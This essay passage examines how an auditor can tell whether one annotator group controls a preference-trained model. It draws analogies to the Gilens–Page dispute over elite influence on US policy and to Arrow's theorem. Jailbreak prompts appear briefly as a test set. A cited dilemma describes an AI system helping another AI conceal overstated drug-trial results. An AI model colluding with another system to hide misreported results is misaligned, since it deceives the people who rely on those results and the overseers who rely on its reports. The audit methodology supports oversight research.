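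Gopinadh and colleagues call the best-matched group the majority, but it was no larger than the others. The pooled model's overall accuracy was 46.9 percent, worse than a coin flip, so it is hard to say that the model followed anyone's preferences. They tested the model on a quarter of the raters, or roughly 80 comparisons per group, so chance could account for much of the difference between groups.

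Training separate reward models for different clusters of preferences raised accuracy to 67.9 percent and narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-matched groups from 15.9 to 9.6 points. This suggests that pooling discarded useful information about what the groups wanted. But the experiment provides little evidence about whether any group had control, because the reward model was a simple logistic regression and the experiment didn't train a language model or test what happened when one group's labels changed.

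A group can gain control by labelling more consistently than the other annotators. If a group supplies 40 percent of the labels and 90 percent of its labels favour the same response, it can outvote the others even when up to 76.7 percent of their labels favour the alternative. If only 60 percent of the group's labels agree, that limit falls to 56.7 percent. Nurses, for example, might agree with each other because they share training, while the other annotators disagree among themselves. An auditor can detect this by having several members of each group label the same pairs. If every pair has only one label, the auditor can't directly measure agreement within a group.

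A developer might **give experts' labels more weight**. If a group provides 20 percent of the labels and each counts double, its effective share rises to one third. When united, it can then outweigh a majority of up to 75 percent of the other labels. If each of its labels counts more than four times, the united group always wins. An ordinary count of labels would miss this. The evidence is in the training code, or in the dataset if the developer applied the weights by duplicating examples.

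**Writing the instructions.** A group can also gain control by telling the other annotators what to prefer. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a public dataset in which raters judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 52.4 percent of these prompts, compared with 3.7 percent for the model trained on the harmlessness labels and 25.1 percent for a model trained on both. The instructions probably explain much of this difference, but they may not explain all of it, because the two halves contain different comparisons.

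If nurses write the guidelines and the other annotators follow them, the others' labels will match the nurses' preferences. The nurses may then supply only a few labels, or none, and there will be hardly any contested prompts on which to test their influence. An auditor can look for that influence by reading the guidelines and checking whether the same annotators label the same pairs differently under different instructions.

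## What happened when political scientists asked the same question about the rich?

In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page asked whether US policy follows the preferences of average citizens or those of economic elites. They faced the same problem as the auditor, because the two groups usually want the same things. The dispute that followed has lasted more than a decade. It is unusually easy to see where the two sides disagree, because the critics reanalysed Gilens's own data.

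Gilens and his research assistants had collected 1,779 cases from 1981 to 2002 in which a national survey asked whether people favoured or opposed a proposed policy change. From each survey, Gilens estimated support at the 50th income percentile, to represent the average citizen, and at the 90th, to represent economic elites. These "elites" were affluent rather than very rich, since the 90th percentile meant a household income of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars. The team then checked whether each change happened within four years and recorded which powerful interest groups had taken a side. In an audit of a preference-trained model, each proposal would correspond to a prompt, its adoption or failure to the model's choice, and each income group to an annotator group.

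### From agreement to influence

Across the proposals, support among middle-income people and support among the affluent had a correlation of 0.94, where 1 is a perfect correlation. To separate the two, Gilens and Page used multiple regression, which estimates how strongly each factor predicts an outcome while holding the others constant. A larger coefficient means a stronger association with a proposal's adoption.

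| Whose preferences | Coefficient when entered alone | Coefficient when all three are entered together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Economic elites | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

The first column has the same defect as an agreement rate, because it counts an outcome as a group's influence even if the group merely liked it. In the second column, average citizens lose almost all of their apparent influence.

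A simplified calculation shows where it went. Interest groups' positions were almost unrelated to either income group's preferences, so we can leave them out. If we also assume that support varied equally widely in both income groups, the coefficient for average citizens with elites held constant is

$$b = \frac{0.64 - 0.81\rho}{1 - \rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two groups' preferences. Gilens and Page did not use 0.94 for this. Both estimates come from the same survey, so a slanted question could push both in the same direction, and they calculated that shared errors of this kind had inflated the correlation from 0.78. With $\rho = 0.78$, the second term in the numerator is 0.63. That is the coefficient average citizens would have shown on their own if they had no influence at all and simply shared elites' views to this degree. They showed 0.64, which leaves a $b$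 of about 0.02. The same calculation for elites gives 0.79, and both figures are close to the published ones.

In the full model, when the other two groups are neutral, a proposal has about a 30 percent chance of adoption whether few or most average citizens support it. The chance is 18 percent if one in five affluent citizens support it and 45 percent if four in five do.

Gilens and Page wrote that ordinary citizens often get the policies they want, but as "coincidental beneficiaries" of their agreement with the affluent, which is luck in Brian Barry's sense. When a majority of citizens disagrees with economic elites or organized interests, they wrote, "they generally lose". Anyone with the dataset could check this second claim by counting the outcomes of those disagreements.

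### The 185 disputed policies

In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that majorities of the middle and the rich (the same 50th and 90th percentiles) agreed on 1,594 proposals, or 89.6 percent, and disagreed on 185.

| Majority in favour | Proposals | Passed | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups | 978 | 385 | 39% |
| Only the rich | 107 | 40 | 37% |
| Only the middle | 78 | 20 | 26% |
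| Neither group | 616 | 143 | 23% |

A group wins a dispute when a proposal it favours passes or one it opposes fails. The rich won 98 disputes (53 percent), with 40 proposals passed and 58 blocked. The middle won 87 (47 percent), with 20 passed and 67 blocked. If the two groups were equally likely to win, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 41 percent of the time (p = 0.41). The result is similar for the 101 disputes where the groups' support differed by ten points or more. The rich won 56 of these and the middle won 45.

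So the middle does not "generally lose" to the affluent. The rich won 98 of 185 disputes, or 53 percent, and sampling error puts their true win rate anywhere from about 46 to 60 percent. The range should be somewhat wider, because the disputes are not all separate events. Omar Bashir, another critic of the 2014 article, found at least nine survey questions about the North American Free Trade Agreement in the data, each counted as a separate win for the wealthy. But no reasonable allowance for this would make the rich's win rate comparable to a de facto dictator's.

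An even split is the wrong benchmark, though, because most proposals fail whoever supports them, and in these disputes the middle was more often the side that wanted no change. Only 60 of the 185 proposals (32 percent) passed. If each had faced that same chance regardless of who favoured it, the rich would have won about 87 disputes and the middle about 98, the reverse of what happened. Branham and colleagues allow for the status quo's advantage by comparing passage rates, which are 37 percent for proposals only the rich favoured and 26 percent for those only the middle favoured. They report the difference as significant at p = 0.05, but that figure fits only a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that the rich could not do worse. A two-sided test gives about 0.09. The disputes therefore suggest, but do not quite establish, that the rich count for more than the middle.

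The four passage rates also show how both camps could be partly right. Support from the rich raises the passage rate by about 14 points, from 23 to 37 percent when the middle is opposed and from 26 to 39 percent when it is in favour. Support from the middle adds only about 2 points when the position of the rich stays the same. Gilens and Page found the same lopsided pattern, but these rates come from the counts that Branham and colleagues used to argue against them. The rich can matter several times as much as the middle and still lose almost half of their disputes, because neither group's support makes much difference to whether a proposal passes. Gilens and Page's own model, which also includes interest groups, explains only about 7 percent of the variation in outcomes.

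The 1,594 agreed proposals don't help compare the two groups, at least when only majorities count. They determine the sum of the two effects, 14 plus 2, which equals the difference between the passage rates when both groups are in favour (39 percent) and when neither is (23 percent). The difference between the effects, about 12 points, is the gap between 37 and 26 percent, and it comes entirely from the 185 disputes.

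Gilens and Page drew more information from the agreed proposals by using the degree of support, which does predict outcomes. Branham and colleagues found that when both majorities were in favour, 44 percent of proposals passed if the rich were keener and 35 percent if the middle was. When both were opposed, 17 percent passed if the rich were more strongly against and 28 percent if the middle was. Branham and colleagues also refitted the regression to the agreed proposals alone and got almost the same result as with the full data. When they fitted it to the 185 disputes alone, they could not establish that either group's preferences made any difference.

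This leaves Gilens and Page with some evidence that the enthusiasm of the affluent counts for more, but only on proposals where the two majorities wanted the same outcome. It does not support their sentence about what happens when the majorities disagree. An audit could have the same weakness if it predicted a reward model's scores from the size of each group's majority. The nurses' enthusiasm might predict the scores very well on prompts where every group prefers the same response, and a reader could easily mistake this for a finding that the scores follow the nurses' preference when the groups disagree.

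The rich look somewhat stronger when the comparison includes the poor, at the 10th percentile. Of the 91 proposals that only the rich favoured, 35 (38 percent) passed, compared with 11 of the 54 (20 percent) that the middle and the poor favoured but the rich opposed. Proposals that only the middle favoured passed about as often as those that only the rich favoured (9 of 24), but 24 cases are too few to show much.

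Counting wins also gives every dispute equal weight. Branham and colleagues could classify 166 of the 185 proposals as liberal, conservative or neutral. The rich got 15 conservative and 8 liberal policies passed that the middle opposed, while in 22 years the middle got no conservative policy passed that the rich opposed. A nearly even record can still move policy in one direction if the two groups win different kinds of policies. Branham and colleagues also accept that small yearly differences may add up.

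### Could the overlap have produced a false result?

Bashir (2015) also criticized the regression. He suspected that because the two groups had such similar preferences, the regression could estimate average citizens' influence as near zero even if it was large. To test this, he generated artificial datasets in which the preferences of average citizens and elites were correlated at 0.78. He set the true coefficients at 0.41 for average citizens and 0.76 for elites, used them to calculate an outcome for each imaginary proposal, and converted each outcome to a yes or no. When he ran the regression on these datasets, it put the coefficient for average citizens at 0.05 or below in more than 20 percent of trials.

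Gilens replied in 2016 that correlated predictors make estimates less precise but do not bias them. A correlation of 0.78 makes the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) about 1.6 times what it would be with uncorrelated predictors. The published standard errors were 0.08, which already includes this increase, so a true value of 0.41 would be almost five standard errors above the estimate of 0.03. Gilens also recalculated the standard errors from 2,000 random resamples of the real data and got nearly the same values.

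He then found two steps in Bashir's procedure that explained the alarming result. Converting the outcomes to yes or no had shrunk the true coefficient from 0.41 to 0.30 before the regression began. More importantly, Bashir had generated about 50,000 datasets and kept only the roughly 5 percent in which each group's coefficient, when entered alone, was close to the published one. The formula above shows that if the correlation is 0.78 and the separate coefficients are near 0.64 and 0.81, the joint coefficient for average citizens has to be small, whatever true value generated the data. The filter therefore kept datasets that had unusually low estimates by chance, and their average was 0.11. When Gilens reran the simulation without the conversion or the filter, the average estimate was 0.41, matching the true value, and only 0.7 percent of the estimates were near zero.

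Gilens has the stronger argument. Even if he should have kept the conversion because real policy outcomes are yes or no, 0.30 is still more than three standard errors above 0.03. Chance combined with similar preferences is therefore not a good explanation of the published result.

His reply deals only with chance, however. He acknowledges that errors shared by the two predictors bias the coefficients, so the result depends on the correction that lowered the correlation from 0.94 to 0.78. Putting 0.94 into the formula instead gives roughly −1.0 for average citizens and 1.8 for elites, which would mean that public support strongly harms a proposal. Gilens and Page also got implausible coefficients from an uncorrected regression and took them as a sign of shared survey error. They estimated the size of that error from 116 sets of survey questions, each set on the same issue in the same year.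 Branham and colleagues doubt that anyone can tell how much of the 0.94 is error and how much is real agreement between the groups.

Another of Bashir's findings does not depend on his simulation. He swapped the two income groups' coefficients, giving average citizens 0.76 and elites 0.03, and the model still correctly predicted almost the same number of policy changes. By that measure, two opposite accounts of who has influence fit the record about equally well. An auditor should expect the same when groups rarely disagree.

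### Is it enough to get one's way by coincidence?

Peter Enns (2015) accepted that policy might respond only to the affluent and asked how much middle-income people would lose if it did. He used the term "coincidental representation" for cases where a government follows one group and another group gets what it wants because the two groups want similar things.

Enns argued that this can happen even when the groups differ noticeably. Suppose 72 percent of the middle and 60 percent of the rich favour more school funding, while 52 percent of the middle and 40 percent of the rich favour a higher minimum wage. The groups are 12 points apart on both policies, and their majorities disagree on the minimum wage. But school funding has more support than the minimum wage increase in both groups. If a government can pass only one of the two and picks the more popular one, it will choose school funding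 no matter which group it listens to.

To see how common this was, Enns took the 18 percent of proposals on which the two groups' support differed by more than ten points. Enns (2026) has since argued, in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, that this restriction can itself mislead. Even on these proposals, the two groups' support had a correlation of 0.68. He then calculated each proposal's chance of adoption if the government had ignored the rich and responded to the middle as strongly as Gilens believed it responded to the rich. About two thirds of the new predictions fell inside the 95 percent confidence intervals around the old ones. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the estimated response to the rich was very uncertain (0.47, with a standard error of 0.18), which widened the intervals and made it easier for other predictions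 to fall inside them.

In *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, Gilens (2015) replied that he had repeatedly distinguished a group's influence over policy from the match between its preferences and policy. He also disputed how close the match was, since the affluent were twice as likely as middle-income people to get the policies they strongly favoured. Enns answered that this figure came from 5.1 percent of the data. By his calculation, giving middle-income people the same success rate on those proposals would have changed only 20 outcomes between 1981 and 2004.

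Their positions conflict less than the tone of the exchange suggests. Enns wanted to know why middle-income voters do not revolt, so it mattered to him whether they get roughly what the affluent get. Gilens and Page were asking who decides policy, and they doubted that people who believe in majority rule would be content with "democracy by coincidence", because it gives the majority no assurance of getting what it wants when the elite disagrees.

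Enns's figures for strong partisans show how much can depend on whether groups agree. Between 1999 and 2002, strong Democrats and strong Republicans differed by at least ten points on 72 percent of proposals. Policy closely followed the preferences of strong Republicans, with a coefficient of 0.79, but hardly followed those of strong Democrats, with a statistically insignificant 0.10. When Enns calculated what would have happened if policy had followed the Democrats instead, 76 percent of the predictions for proposals on which the two sides diverged fell outside the intervals. The middle-income group had done fairly well without demonstrable influence because it agreed with the affluent, but strong Democrats had no comparable agreement with strong Republicans.

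The value of coincidental representation therefore depends partly on how long the agreement will last. Enns points to research showing that different groups' opinions usually move in parallel over time, in which case the middle could go on getting its way for decades. But nothing in the political system guarantees this. The same applies to nurses in an audit. Suppose new evidence convinces them that a model should warn users about a certain drug combination, while the other annotators still prefer shorter answers without the warning. If the nurses have influence, their new labels can change the model, but if they have only been agreeing with the majority, the retrained model will leave the warning out. The 95 percent agreement rate from last year's audit would have given them no reason to expect that omission.

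The agreement may not be a coincidence. Gilens and Page acknowledge that elites may shape what the public wants, and Enns suggests that uniform political messages may keep people from connecting policies with their own economic interests. Either would resemble the earlier case in which nurses write the guidelines that other annotators follow. Counting disputes would not reveal that kind of power. Gilens and Page point out that elites shaping opinion might explain the high correlation between the groups' preferences, but it would not give average citizens more influence over policy.

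Even the coefficient of 0.76 may partly measure coincidence. Gilens and Page used people at the 90th percentile as a stand-in for the truly wealthy, whose opinions they could not measure across so many issues. In a 2011 survey with 13 policy questions, the preferences of the top 2 percent of earners correlated at 0.91 with those of the top 10 percent, but at only 0.69 with those of the average respondent. Enns raises the possibility that the very rich steer policy at the expense of both the middle and the merely affluent. The preferences of the affluent would then predict policy better than those of the middle only because the affluent agree with the very rich more often. Similarly, if nurses' preferences predict a model's choices better than the majority's do, the nurses may have influence, or they may share the views of a group the audit left out, such as the doctors who wrote the labelling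 instructions.

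## How is the claim tested on prompts where the groups disagree?

The clearest evidence about income groups came from the 185 proposals on which the rich and the middle class wanted different outcomes. An auditor can similarly test a preference-trained model by setting aside the prompts on which the groups agree and counting how often the model follows each group's preference on the rest.

Suppose a model follows either group G or the majority of the other annotators, and departs from that rule on 5 percent of prompts. When G and the majority make the same choice, the model produces it 95 percent of the time under either hypothesis. The 940 shared prompts in the earlier audit therefore leave the odds between the hypotheses unchanged, and adding more such prompts wouldn't help. On a contested prompt, the model produces G's choice 95 percent of the time if it follows G and 5 percent of the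 time if it follows the majority. Each time it produces the majority's choice on a contested prompt, the odds that it follows G fall by a factor of 19.

The shared prompts help estimate the error rate, which was 5 percent in that audit, but the model may err more often where people find the choice difficult.

### The procedure

1. Before looking at the model's choices, the auditor fixes the groups, the topics and the error rate above which a claim of control fails. Someone who tries dozens of groupings afterwards will probably find one that matches the model by luck.
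2. For each prompt, the auditor works out every group's vote. For the group under test, the auditor also works out which response most of the other annotators prefer, and by how much.
3. The auditor sorts the prompts by profile, putting together all those on which the groups divide in the same way.
4. The auditor records which response the model chooses on each prompt.
5. For each profile, the auditor reports the number of prompts and the share on which the model sided with the group under test.

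A reward model's choice is the response it scores higher, but a language model's choice is harder to record. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, show the model both responses and ask which is better, because the probabilities it assigns to responses it would rarely write may be unreliable. The order of the responses can affect the answer. When Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, reversed the two options in a set of dilemmas, about 92.5 percent of the models' choices stayed the same. That consistency is reassuring for their purposes, but the 7.5 percent that changed would exceed a 5 percent error allowance. An auditor can ask in both orders and count the comparison as undecided if the answers differ.

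If an audit contains few contested prompts, the auditor can write more. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) generates over 300,000 scenarios that each force a choice between values. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) uses a psychological theory that arranges ten basic values in a circle, and pairs values from opposite sides, such as power and universalism. Prompts written to divide nurses from other annotators would still need labels from both groups, and choosing prompts this way can bias the result.

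### The eight profiles for three groups

When three groups each choose between two responses, there are eight possible combinations of choices. The table extends the earlier one to all eight, again assuming that the groups are the same size and that everyone within a group makes the same choice.

| Profile | Nurses | Teachers | Lawyers | Majority | Group that stands alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
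| 1 | A | A | A | A | none |
| 2 | A | A | B | A | lawyers |
| 3 | A | B | A | A | teachers |
| 4 | B | A | A | A | nurses |
| 5 | B | B | B | B | none |
| 6 | B | B | A | B | lawyers |
| 7 | B | A | B | B | teachers |
| 8 | A | B | B | B | nurses |

Each group's column also lists what the model would produce if that group were the dictator. The nurses' column differs from the majority's only in profiles 4 and 8, so only those two can distinguish control by the nurses from majority rule. Profiles 2 and 6 do the same for the lawyers, and 3 and 7 for the teachers.

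The other profiles can still rule out the nurses as dictators. If the model regularly produces B on profile 2, the nurses don't dictate, because they wanted A. But if it produces A, either the nurses or the teachers may have dictated, or the model may have followed the majority.

Combining profiles 4 and 8, which are mirror images, can mislead an auditor if the letters have a consistent meaning. Suppose A is always the more cautious reply and the model always chooses it, whatever anyone prefers. The model's choice then matches the nurses' preference every time they alone want caution and never when they alone want bluntness. If the nurses want caution in nine in ten of the cases where they stand alone, their combined win rate is 90 percent, which looks like control. Separate rates of 100 percent for caution and 0 percent for bluntness show that the model just favours caution.

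The number of profiles doubles with each added group. Ten groups have 1,024 profiles, more than the number of prompts in the example audit, so most profiles would have one prompt or none. The auditor can then record only G's vote, the option most of the others want, and the size of that majority. This also works when groups differ in size. If there are 20 nurses, 10 teachers and 70 lawyers, profile 2 is contested for the nurses even though the teachers agree with them, because 70 of the other 80 annotators want B.

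### One group against everyone else

The profile in which one group opposes all the others is also central to proofs of Arrow's theorem. The textbook chapter *Arrow's impossibility result* calls a set of people "almost decisive" for $x$ against $y$ if society prefers $x$ whenever everyone in the set prefers $x$ and everyone outside it prefers $y$. ("Decisive" has a different meaning in the theory of voting power.) A dictator wins whatever the others prefer, even when they are all opposed. The auditor can therefore conclude, without further assumptions, that a group that regularly loses on this profile is not a dictator.

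The chapter proves that, under Arrow's conditions, a person who is almost decisive over one pair of alternatives is a dictator over every pair. Suppose J is almost decisive for $x$ against $y$. J prefers $x$ to $y$ and $y$ to $z$, and everyone else prefers $y$ to both $x$ and $z$.

- Society prefers $x$ to $y$, because J does and everyone else is opposed.
- Society prefers $y$ to $z$, because everyone does.
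- Society's preferences must form a consistent ranking, so it prefers $x$ to $z$.

The example leaves open how the others rank $x$ against $z$. One of Arrow's conditions requires society's ranking of $x$ and $z$ to depend only on people's preferences between those two, so J's preference must decide it however the others rank them. Repeating the argument with the alternatives swapped shows that J decides every other pair too. *Theory Arrow*, a version of the proof written for a computer to check, uses the same approach.

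An auditor can't use this shortcut to infer control of a whole model from a few wins. Standard preference training doesn't satisfy the condition about pairs, and it can even violate unanimity. The proof also connects one pair to another through a shared alternative, but a prompt about vaccines and a prompt about tax have no responses in common.

In the proof, "everyone outside" also means literally everyone. In the test, a prompt counts as contested if just a bare majority of the others opposes G, and prevailing against 52 percent of them takes much less power than prevailing against all of them.

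### Why the margin matters

G won 9 of the 60 contested prompts in the earlier audit. With an error rate of 5 percent, a de facto dictator should win about 57 and a group with no influence on the model should win about 3. Nine wins fits neither prediction well, but it makes sense given how evenly the other annotators split.

Suppose G supplies 20 percent of the labels and the model follows a majority vote in which every label has equal weight. As calculated earlier, a united G then wins if fewer than 62.5 percent of the other labels oppose it and loses if more do.

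| Others' majority against G | Contested prompts | Expected wins if G dictates, with 5% errors | Expected wins under equal-weight voting, without errors | G's actual wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 62.5% | 12 | about 11 | up to 12 | 9 |
| Above 62.5% | 48 | about 46 | 0 | 0 |

Dictatorship can't explain the second row, because the model would have had to make an error on all 48 prompts. Equal-weight voting can explain it. At a 5 percent error rate, errors might have given G two or three of those prompts, but there is still about a 9 percent chance that G would get none.

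Equal-weight voting can also explain the three losses in the first row, because G may have been split. A 75–25 split among its labels, for example, lowers the limit to 56.3 percent. An auditor who has the individual labels should therefore count them for each prompt rather than rely on the 62.5 percent threshold.

So G probably has some influence. On nine prompts the result matched G's preference although most of the others wanted something else, and a fair vote would have had the same result only because it counted G's labels. But this is no more influence than any united group with 20 percent of the labels would have. If only the close prompts were reported, G's win rate would be 75 percent, which a reader could easily mistake for control.

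The margins can also show whether G's labels carry extra weight. Let $s^*$ be the largest majority that G overcomes when united. Rearranging the earlier condition for a win gives G's effective share of the vote:

$$w = \frac{2s^* - 1}{2s^*}$$

If G stops winning when the majority reaches 62.5 percent, its effective share is 20 percent, the same as its share of the labels. If it keeps winning until the majority reaches 75 percent, its effective share is one third, as if each of its labels counted twice.

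| Others' majority | Every label counts equally | G's labels count double | G dictates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 62.5% | G wins | G wins | G wins |
| 62.5% to 75% | G loses | G wins | G wins |
| Above 75% | G loses | G loses | G wins |

The 48 losses are evidence against dictatorship wherever they fall in the last two rows, but they are evidence against double weighting only if some fall between 62.5 and 75 percent. With a real model, the change from winning to losing will be gradual because labels on other prompts also affect the scores.

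In the earlier variant of the audit, the model's choices matched G's preference on 57 of the 60 contested prompts, so they must have matched it on at least 45 of the 48 lopsided ones, which equal-weight voting can't explain.

This test requires enough annotators to measure the margin. If an auditor asks only three outsiders about each prompt, the majority is always 67 or 100 percent, so every prompt looks lopsided even if the wider pool is split 55–45. G's ordinary wins on close prompts could then look like victories over large majorities. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), which examines annotators' disagreements over hateful and offensive posts, acknowledges that a 2–1 split may mean only that one annotator misread the post.

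### Ties and missing preferences

A prompt can't test G's control if G's own members split evenly, because G then has no majority preference. If the other annotators split evenly, G's votes decide the outcome under both majority rule and dictatorship, so the prompt is as uninformative as one where the groups agree.

The model may also fail to choose a side. Buyl and colleagues allow a preference to be +1, −1 or 0, where 0 means indifference, and compute their measures only on pairs where the person or model under study has a preference. An auditor who drops undecided prompts should report how many there were. Suppose the model sides with G on 9 contested prompts, with the others on 11, and with neither on 40. G's win rate is 45 percent without the undecided prompts and 15 percent with them.

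Annotators may be indifferent too. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) examines what pooled labels measure when several responses to a prompt are acceptable. If 20 nurses would accept either reply but have to choose one, they may split 11 to 9, and the auditor will record a divided vote even though hardly any of them care which reply wins. Allowing "either is fine" as an answer would keep many of these prompts out of the contested set.

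### Control of one topic, or by two groups together

The earlier example, in which nurses win on medicine but lose every dispute about tax, fits a class of rules that *Aggregation* calls voting by committees. Under these rules, each issue has its own list of coalitions strong enough to win.

Suppose G's nine wins had all come from ten contested prompts about medication, with about 80 percent of the other annotators opposed each time. G's overall win rate would still be 15 percent, but it would be 90 percent on medication and zero elsewhere. Splitting the results by margin would show that a group with a 20 percent share couldn't have won those prompts under equal-weight voting, and splitting them by topic would show that all the wins were on medication.

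The auditor should then check G's share of the labels on that topic, since G might be winning there only because it supplied most of them, like the 60 nurses in the earlier example.

Two groups may also have power together that neither has alone. For example, with five equal groups, a model might side with the nurses and teachers whenever they agree, even if the other three groups all want the alternative. When the nurses and teachers disagree, the model follows the majority of all five. Testing either group alone would show that it wins some contested prompts and loses others. To find the joint control, the auditor has to treat the pair as a single group and examine the prompts where both want one response and most of the other groups want the alternative.

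The benchmark also has to change when the auditor tests combinations of groups. Two groups with 20 percent of the labels each have 40 percent together, so when they agree they should beat majorities of up to 83.3 percent without any special treatment. Ten groups form 45 pairs and 120 trios, and some of these will look powerful by chance, so the auditor should choose in advance which combinations to test.

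Arrow's conditions rule out this kind of shared power. The proof in *Arrow's impossibility result* takes the smallest almost decisive set and shows that it has only one member. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a result by Allan Gibbard that relaxes the requirement of a consistent ranking slightly, so that indifference need not carry over from one pair to the next. He showed that the remaining rules are oligarchies, in which society strictly prefers $x$ to $y$ whenever all the oligarchs do, and never when any oligarch strictly prefers $y$ to $x$. Two oligarchs would win every dispute in which they agreed, and each could block the other when they disagreed.

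### Measuring which principle prevails

Researchers use similar measures to find out which of two conflicting principles prevails. Buyl and colleagues studied two public datasets in which people had compared pairs of responses. For each of 21 principles, such as "reject cruelty" and "be helpful", they had the language model GPT-4o judge which response fit the principle better, if either. The principles here correspond to annotator groups, and the human annotator's choice corresponds to the model's output.

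Each pair of responses falls into one of three cases. In a consensus, at least one principle favours a response and none favours the other. In a conflict, at least two principles favour different responses. In the remaining case, no principle favours either response. Only 15 to 20 percent of the pairs were conflicts, and only those could show which principles took precedence.

For two principles $c$ and $c'$, Buyl and colleagues define the "principle supremacy" of $c$ over $c'$ as

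$$PS_{c>c'} = \Pr(\text{annotator sides with } c \mid c \text{ and } c' \text{ disagree})$$

leaving out pairs on which the annotator is indifferent. A principle is "absolute" if its supremacy over every other principle is 1. They also fit a priority weight to each principle, so that the difference between two weights predicts the supremacy through the same formula that turns reward scores into probabilities.

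Supremacy resembles the win rate on contested prompts, but it counts only two of the 21 votes, so an absolute principle may just be one that is always in the majority. In the table of eight profiles, suppose only profiles 2 and 3 occur and the model follows the majority. The nurses then win every time they disagree with the lawyers or the teachers. Their supremacy over both groups is 1, so they count as absolute, although they have no more power than anyone else. They are in the same position as Zelig, the committee member who always copies his neighbour. Only profiles 4 and 8, where the nurses stand alone, would show that they have no extra power.

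Buyl and colleagues found no absolute principle among the human annotators, and took this as a sign that annotators fully use their freedom to weigh principles against one another. Noise could have produced the same result. In the dataset from the AI company Anthropic, annotators went against the principles in 28.9 percent of the cases where the principles agreed. With that many departures, even a principle that overrode all the others would lose some conflicts.

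GPT-4o went against a consensus less than 1 percent of the time but, as Buyl and colleagues point out, it had also judged what the principles favoured. For the same reason, an auditor should not use the model under test to estimate how nurses or teachers would vote.

Chen and colleagues avoid the problem of additional votes by assigning one dominant value to each option. They gave three language models 5,728 dilemmas from advice forums on Reddit. For each pair of values, they measured how often the model chose the option assigned to each value, and called this the value's winning rate. All three models tended to favour exploration and growth over benevolence and connection. But the measure has no equivalent of a margin. A model might choose a new job over staying near friends because it generally puts growth first, or because the job was much the better option in that dilemma.

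In the dilemmas used by Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, several values can support the same action. In one, an AI system can report that another system has overstated the results of a drug trial, which upholds truthfulness, or help conceal this, which supports both collaboration and the protection of sick children. When a model chooses an action, every value that supports the action is credited with a win. Chiu and colleagues use the results of 3,000 dilemmas to give each of 16 values an Elo rating, the kind of score used to rank chess players. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that this method rarely tests a value in isolation. For example, a value that often appears alongside privacy will be credited with many of the same wins, even if it never affects the model's choice.

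Chiu and colleagues also found that models' priorities depend on who is affected. The leading models all ranked privacy first or second overall, but across ten models, privacy ranked an average of 5.9 places higher when it concerned humans than when it concerned other AI systems.

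## How can a test restricted to disagreements still give the wrong answer?

A test of which group gets its way can give the wrong answer even if it counts only the cases where two groups disagree. Martin Gilens used a version of this test on US policy in 2005, nine years before his article with Page, and other researchers copied it for two decades. Enns showed in 2026 that Gilens's version can make a group with influence appear to have none. This happens partly because of how Gilens defined disagreement. An auditor of a preference-trained model can avoid that problem by defining disagreement strictly, but other errors remain possible.

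### Gilens's ten-point gap

Gilens kept only proposals on which support in two income groups differed by more than ten percentage points. For the poor and the affluent (the 10th and 90th income percentiles), this left 723 of the 1,779 proposals. He then estimated, separately for each group, how strongly support predicted adoption. On the full set, the coefficients were 0.31 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent. On the 723, they were 0.02 and 0.46. He concluded that when the groups' views differ, policy is "virtually unrelated" to what low- and middle-income people want.

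For example, suppose there are six equally common kinds of proposal, and the groups differ by 20 points on each.

| Keener group | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affluent | 20% | 40% | 35% |
| Affluent | 40% | 60% | 45% |
| Affluent | 60% | 80% | 55% |
| Poor | 40% | 20% | 15% |
| Poor | 60% | 40% | 25% |
| Poor | 80% | 60% | 35% |

Within the top three rows, and within the bottom three, adoption rises by 10 points for every 20 points of support, whichever group's support we use. But a straight line through all six rows rises by only about 2 points for every 20 points of support among the poor, compared with about 13 for the affluent. The proposals the poor support least and those they support most both pass 35 percent of the time.

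This is Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within each part of the data disappears or reverses in the combined data. It arises here because proposals that the affluent like more pass more often at any given level of support. These proposals also tend to have low support among the poor, since a group that is 20 points less supportive than another can't be above 80 percent. Combining the two kinds of proposal therefore pairs high adoption rates with low support among the poor, which hides the upward slope. For the affluent, the higher adoption rates coincide with high support, which exaggerates the slope.

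Enns found both conditions in Gilens's data. He also found that the affluent were more often the keener group, which makes the distortion worse. To see whether these conditions could produce the published result, he generated 1,000 artificial datasets in which support had the same averages, range and correlation between groups as in the real surveys. He gave both groups the same coefficient, 0.164, and included a head start estimated from the real data. When he applied Gilens's restriction, the typical estimate was −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent.

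### The correction and its limits

A simple remedy is to add an indicator to the regression for which group favored the policy more, so that the head start no longer distorts the slope. On the real data, this raised the coefficient for the poor from 0.02 to 0.33 and lowered the coefficient for the affluent from 0.46 to 0.31. Taken at face value, these results suggest that policy responds about equally to both groups.

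Enns then tested the remedy on artificial data in which only one group had any influence. His supplement reports the results.

| Data | Indicator added? | Estimate for the poor | Estimate for the affluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real proposals | No | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| Simulated, equal influence | No | −0.01 | 0.49 |
| Real proposals | Yes | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Simulated, equal influence | Yes | 0.32 | 0.31 |
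| Simulated, only the affluent have influence | Yes | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Simulated, only the poor have influence | Yes | 0.33 | 0.29 |

The last four rows are practically the same. After the correction, a group with no influence scores about 0.3, because each regression includes only one group and the two groups' support still has a correlation of 0.60 on the restricted proposals. Two groups can have a ten-point gap in support on every proposal and still like and dislike the same ones.

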